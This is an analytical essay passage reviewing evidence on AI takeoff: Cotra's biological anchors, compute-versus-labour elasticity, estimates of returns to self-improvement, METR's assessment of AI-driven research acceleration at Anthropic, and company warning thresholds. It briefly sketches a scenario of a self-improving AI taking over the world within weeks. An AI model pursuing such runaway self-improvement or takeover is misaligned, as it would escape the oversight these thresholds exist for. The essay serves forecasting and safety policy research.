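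In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run Open Philanthropy, chose questions whose answers could redirect large sums of money, and explained where the money would go. If there were good arguments that aligning AI would be very hard, funders could spend heavily on persuading developers and governments to cooperate. If there were good arguments that it wouldn't be, they could help the countries and companies most likely to use AI wisely to develop it faster. He also included the question of how funders should invest their savings, because an extra percentage point of return each year on the tens of billions of dollars they held could be worth over $1 billion in a decade.

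The question about alignment easily passes the test of changing a decision, because its two answers would justify nearly opposite actions. For the same reason, a funder who trusted a persuasive but mistaken report could do serious damage, and the formula doesn't account for this danger. Good's guarantee that free evidence does no harm assumes that people know how reliable the evidence is.

Karnofsky estimated that fewer than 20 people were employed to work full-time on such questions. He respected researchers who preferred "bite-sized chunks", but saw much value in tackling the main question directly, even badly. His example was Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines, which treated many sub-questions only briefly and prompted other people to study them properly. AI Impacts works in the opposite direction, starting with narrow sub-questions and building up to the main one. Karnofsky's approach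 makes researchers less likely to spend a year on something that doesn't matter. AI Impacts' pages are easier to check, and they remain useful if the answer to the main question proves wrong.

Karnofsky's list also included takeoff speed. Its appendix, *Detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, sketches three cases. In the fastest, a self-improving AI takes weeks to go from not very capable to able to take over the world. In the next, the world changes beyond recognition over five to ten years. In the slowest, people see clear signs for well over a decade before any point of no return. The faster the takeoff, the stronger the case for working directly on alignment and on the culture of leading AI companies, rather than on improving institutions in general. Karnofsky cited Yudkowsky's 2013 report as the basic framework for the question, but had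 seen little effort to try different assumptions in it and narrow down the plausible scenarios. That was the second of Yudkowsky's three steps, and nine years after the report it was still mostly undone, although Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy had begun work on the topic.

### What the funder supports now

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026 and makes its key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Its *Request for Proposals* had offered about $8–10 million for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning, including tools that break vague questions into measurable ones. After deciding to wind down the fund, Coefficient Giving expected to support fewer of these projects than planned. Under its old name, it had also recommended the *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*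 grant, which provides $1,071,000 over two years for AI experts to forecast AI's capabilities, adoption and economic effects.

Some people would cut this spending further. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction platform Manifold, argues that forecasting has not proved very useful. It estimates that people have put thousands of person-years into forecasting, and argues that a funder who bets on rare, large successes must stop when they don't appear. The criticism is aimed at forecasting and prediction markets, and is weaker against Grace's kind of research. Coefficient Giving had acknowledged part of the problem in its call for proposals, which observed that if a candidate's chance of winning an election moves from 45% to 60%, most people have no clear reason to do anything differently.

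### Measuring which questions are informative

The organisations above all chose questions by judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute, with Open Philanthropy's support, tried to measure how informative different questions are. Between May 2022 and October 2023, its researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named plausible earlier events that would change that probability considerably. The researchers turned these events into 75 yes-or-no questions with precise conditions for each answer. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen.

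One common way to score such a question uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If $p$ is the current probability of the final outcome, $q$ the chance that the earlier event happens, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ the revised probabilities if it does or doesn't, the value of information is

$$V = H(p) - q\,H(p_1) - (1-q)\,H(p_0), \qquad H(x) = -x\log_2 x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

Suppose someone puts the chance of a disaster at 10%, and an event with a 10% chance of happening would raise that estimate to 30%. Learning whether the event happens removes, on average, about 5.5% of the uncertainty. If the event has only a 1% chance of happening but would still raise the estimate to 30%, the figure falls to about 0.5%.

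The institute compared 13 of its questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but that difference was not statistically significant. The best interview question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, scored 6.34% of the maximum possible, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

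Popular questions are an easy benchmark to beat, because people often forecast them for their own sake and not as clues to something else. The scores also come from only eight people, who were making unusually difficult judgements about remote events and low probabilities. The scores show how far the superforecasters expected to change their minds, and nobody can check whether they will until the first questions resolve in 2030. The experts worried much more about AI than the superforecasters did, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the two groups preferred different questions because of their skills or their prior beliefs.

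Yudkowsky had wanted to know the top warning sign, but people who agree on the sign may still disagree about whether it should raise or lower their estimate of the risk. The experts thought extinction more likely if AI systems had first deprived many people of basic freedoms, though only four to six of them had forecast each of these questions. One reader replied that such a loss of freedoms might frighten governments into acting and so reduce the risk. In another of the institute's studies, similarly worried participants expected the risk to be lower after a series of increasingly deadly warnings.

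The score also measures changes in belief, which may not change any decision. In the worked example, the study that was right 55% of the time removes 0.7% of the uncertainty of someone at even odds. That is more than twice the score of the best platform question, but the study was worth nothing to the foundation.

The interviews took a lot of work, and the institute suggested that language models could do some of it. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao et al., 2026) tested how well models choose informative questions. It gave eight models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, along with recent news, and asked for one related question per market that would resolve within a particular 30-day window. It then measured how far the market price moved when the answer came out. More capable models did better, but even Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, all since superseded, only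 narrowly beat a baseline that used random times. Measuring market prices is a firmer test than asking eight people how they expect to react, but it works only where traders can bet on the final outcome and collect their winnings, so it can't be used for questions about human extinction.

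## Which of the 2013 questions can evidence now answer?

Researchers can now study AI systems that do part of the work of AI research. Yudkowsky was pessimistic about what a model could show from the evidence available in 2013, when nobody could study such systems, so the new data may make a question tractable even if he judged it correctly at the time. Four of his topics have gained the most new evidence: the date of an intelligence explosion, the value of researchers relative to computing power, the start and slope of self-improvement, and the warning signs.

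### When advanced AI will arrive

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, forecast when "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, would arrive by estimating when somebody could afford to train it. She started from an estimate that the brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second, and considered several ways training an AI might resemble making a brain. If training takes as much computation as a brain performs while a person grows up, which is roughly a billion seconds, it needs about $10^{24}$ operations. If it takes as much as all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed, it needs about $10^{41}$. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which she made by extrapolating how much training a neural network of roughly the brain's size would need.

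Cotra then projected how much computation a developer could buy each year as chips became cheaper and budgets grew. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two or three years. The chance of transformative AI by a given year depended on how much of her range a developer could afford by then. *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives her results as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

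The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of $10^{17}$. Growth in affordable computation (adjusted for better algorithms) would take about 56 years to cover that difference if it doubled every year, but 17 years if it grew tenfold every year. The forecast therefore depends on the growth rate at least as much as on the biology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, puts recent growth at more than tenfold a year.

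Yudkowsky criticized the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that we can learn very little about when AI will arrive from how much computation the brain does, because engineers don't build AI the way evolution built brains. He wrote that people can predict that a technology will come eventually, but almost never get the date right until it is two years away, and often not even then. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late. Holden Karnofsky replied that the estimates were more useful for setting bounds than for picking a year. He argued that if a developer will be able to afford brain-scale training with known methods this century, advanced AI this century is likely, and a better method would only bring it sooner.

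Alexander reviewed the dispute again in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He credits Cotra with foreseeing the current AI boom and the gains from training larger models, but finds a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. Most forecasts he describes now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. At least one of her inputs, the rate at which the computation needed for a given performance falls, was far from accurate. Tadepalli cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that this computation halved every 8.4 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that it fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025, but also counts improvements made after the first stage of training.

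Yudkowsky was right that the dates were too late. His claim that such estimates are nearly useless has held up less well, because the structure of Cotra's model fit much of what happened later, and better inputs would have moved her date earlier. But those inputs come mostly from systems built after 2013.

Forecasters in 2026 rely mainly on trends in AI systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. In the figures Tadepalli uses, this doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 and every 131 days from 2023. The trend may not last. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive that time horizons should grow in proportion to computing power, so progress would slow if companies couldn't keep buying chips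 at the same rate. They assume that software can't set off an explosion by itself, a main point of disagreement among forecasters. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are also becoming harder to measure as models improve.

The new evidence is strong enough to settle the decision that Yudkowsky described to Shulman. Yudkowsky would have put almost everything into CFAR if his median estimate had been near the end of the century, and very few informed people in 2026 could hold that view. The evidence is still too weak to settle Katja Grace's choice between planning with today's developers and doing slower basic research, because the current range of estimates includes both her five-year and 20-year cases.

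### Researchers against computing power

Yudkowsky asked whether an AI project gains more from smarter researchers or from a thousand times as much computing power. Economists have since estimated a related quantity, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, usually written $\sigma$. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine computing power $K$ and labour $L$ into effective research effort:

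$$F=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on computing power. If $\sigma$ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits research effort. Suppose computing power and researchers have equal weight, and a laboratory gets a thousand times as much computing power but no more researchers. Its research effort rises about 330-fold if $\sigma$ is 2.58, 32-fold if $\sigma$ is 1, and less than twofold if $\sigma$ is 0.5. The same figures apply if the laboratory gets a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips, which is roughly what happens in an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

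Whitfill and Wu used 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They reasoned that a company trying to keep costs down will use more computing power per employee as computing gets cheaper relative to wages, and they estimated $\sigma$ from the size of this shift. Their estimate was 2.58, which suggested that computing power and labor are good substitutes.

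They then redefined one input as the number of experiments a company can afford to run on models nearly as large as the best existing ones, since researchers may need that scale to test their ideas. Operations became cheaper over the decade, but frontier models grew so fast that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages. With this definition, the estimate of $\sigma$ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments.

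We can't tell from the data which definition is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio taken from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. But the second model depends on how that ratio changed over time. Even the first result depends on how they calculate computing prices, and a different method in one of their checks lowers $\sigma$ to 0.89. Their model also treats all labour as alike, which leaves out half of Yudkowsky's question. As Tadepalli points out, models of this type imply that enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

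Other evidence suggests that computing power is less of a constraint than the second model implies. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading models and concluded that caps on computing power alone would probably not slow innovation dramatically. However, the amount of computation used to develop the more compute-intensive innovations had been doubling every year.

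In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a rare account from inside a laboratory, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Kaplan still regarded computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. These statements are compatible because the final training run may use little computing power even if the experiments that made it efficient used a great deal. His figures therefore show that algorithms matter, but not whether researchers or experiments produced them.

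Regulators can already use part of this. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used less than that, and it has recommended a threshold of $10^{25}$ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters might miss dangerous systems. A commenter replied that the strongest models could still have used more, since Anthropic's statement covered only "most" models.

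The larger decision, whether to restrict computing power for research, needs a better estimate of $\sigma$. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised experiments to get one. A laboratory could run them quickly, for example by giving some teams extra computing power and others extra staff or AI assistance.

### Whether self-improvement can sustain itself

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, written for Open Philanthropy, makes Yudkowsky's nuclear analogy measurable. Once AI does the research, doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Those researchers find further improvements, but each one is harder to find than the last. The process accelerates if each doubling of cumulative research input yields more than one doubling of software efficiency.

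Let $r$ be the number of doublings of efficiency that one doubling of research input yields. In the simplest model, with full automation and fixed hardware, each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. If $r$ is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, so progress keeps accelerating. If $r$ is 0.8, each takes 19% longer, so progress slows.

In a talk at Anthropic that September, Davidson guessed that software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years. He thought software progress might become ten times faster once AI could do all the research, unless bottlenecks such as diminishing returns prevented it. He continued this work at Forethought, where in 2025 he and Thomas Houlden estimated a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and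 a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concluded that AI that can replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

Tadepalli collected the published estimates of $r$ and added his own:

| Evidence | Central estimate of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
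| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (a second estimate) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli's estimate for current AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Nearly all the ranges include 1, so we can't tell from the evidence which side of the threshold AI research is on. But a plausible range of 0.5 to 4 is far more informative than anything Yudkowsky had.

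Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough to keep them from holding back the whole process. He estimates the returns on this automation from time horizons and the lengths of research tasks, and finds that they are probably well above the threshold. People always do some of the research in his model, but an explosion can still occur if their share shrinks quickly. Yudkowsky asked whether AI below the human level could start an explosion. On these assumptions, AI doesn't have to match people at everything first.

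When Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as a probability, and the exercise is more useful for deciding what to measure. Learning only how fast AI becomes cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The foundation in the worked example switches from preparing to waiting when the chance of a fast takeoff falls below 40%, so this measurement could change its decision if it accepted the model.

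Efficiency is hard to measure because some algorithms help much more at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with $10^{25}$ operations in one year and $3\times10^{25}$ in the next. Matching the second model with the old algorithms would have taken $10^{26}$ operations, so the new ones look about 3.3 times as efficient. But in a software explosion the hardware stays the same, and if the company tests the new algorithms at the old scale, it might find them only 2.5 times as efficient.

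In this example the correction lowers the estimated growth rate, and so $r$, by about a quarter. A correction that size would leave an estimate of 2 above the threshold but push an estimate of 1.07 below it. Davidson expects the real bias to be small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and he wants them to publish the measurements that would settle this.

Outsiders have recently measured the acceleration itself. In spring 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much. Between August and October, METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Their main estimate, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*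 (2026), was that the scores of Anthropic's models on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates from other reasonable analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

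The 80% figure is the weakest part. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45, which corresponds to $\sigma=1$. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs speeds it up by 100%. On this accounting, AI caused less than half of the acceleration. A faster trend also doesn't prove that a feedback loop exists. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress on its capability index sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the rise of models trained to reason step by step and well before AI did much research.

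So evidence can now address the slope of self-improvement near the human level, but the one good dataset comes from a single company and mostly covers tasks with clear answers. It shows that AI now speeds up AI research, but not whether the process would keep accelerating without more chips or people. Governments need to know this when deciding whether to limit automated research, and the companies hold most of the data needed to find out.

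### Warning signs

In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017), Yudkowsky argued that nobody should wait for a clear signal that advanced AI is close. He described a psychology experiment in which smoke drifted into a waiting room. Most people who were alone reported it, but most groups of three did not, because each person saw the others staying calm. A fire alarm lets everyone leave at once without looking foolish. Yudkowsky thought AI would have no equivalent, since people could dismiss each advance short of artificial general intelligence itself. Even inventors can be surprised. Wilbur Wright, for example, said in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years.

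AI companies have since written something like alarms into their safety policies. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, AI reaches the highest threshold for self-improvement if it can do research fully autonomously or has cut the time needed for a major model improvement to a fifth of what it was in 2024. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research.

People already disagree about whether AI has sped up Anthropic's research enough to cross the company's warning threshold. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),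 METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, thought that it had been crossed, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

This partly supports Yudkowsky, because a threshold that depends on a disputed estimate doesn't give everyone the same clear signal at the same time, as a fire alarm does. But it did make outsiders look for the acceleration, and Mowshowitz reports that the results moved many people towards shorter timelines. The thresholds are therefore a better warning than Yudkowsky expected.

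Tests on well-specified tasks provide little evidence of whether AI can choose promising research directions. Public tests cover only released models, while companies do their research with stronger internal ones. In an earlier risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and objected to the survey's small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked a large acceleration before full automation, which is the case Tadepalli's model describes.

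In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Laboratories would not pass a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A laboratory could therefore stay within its limit on loss while its models became much better at AI research.
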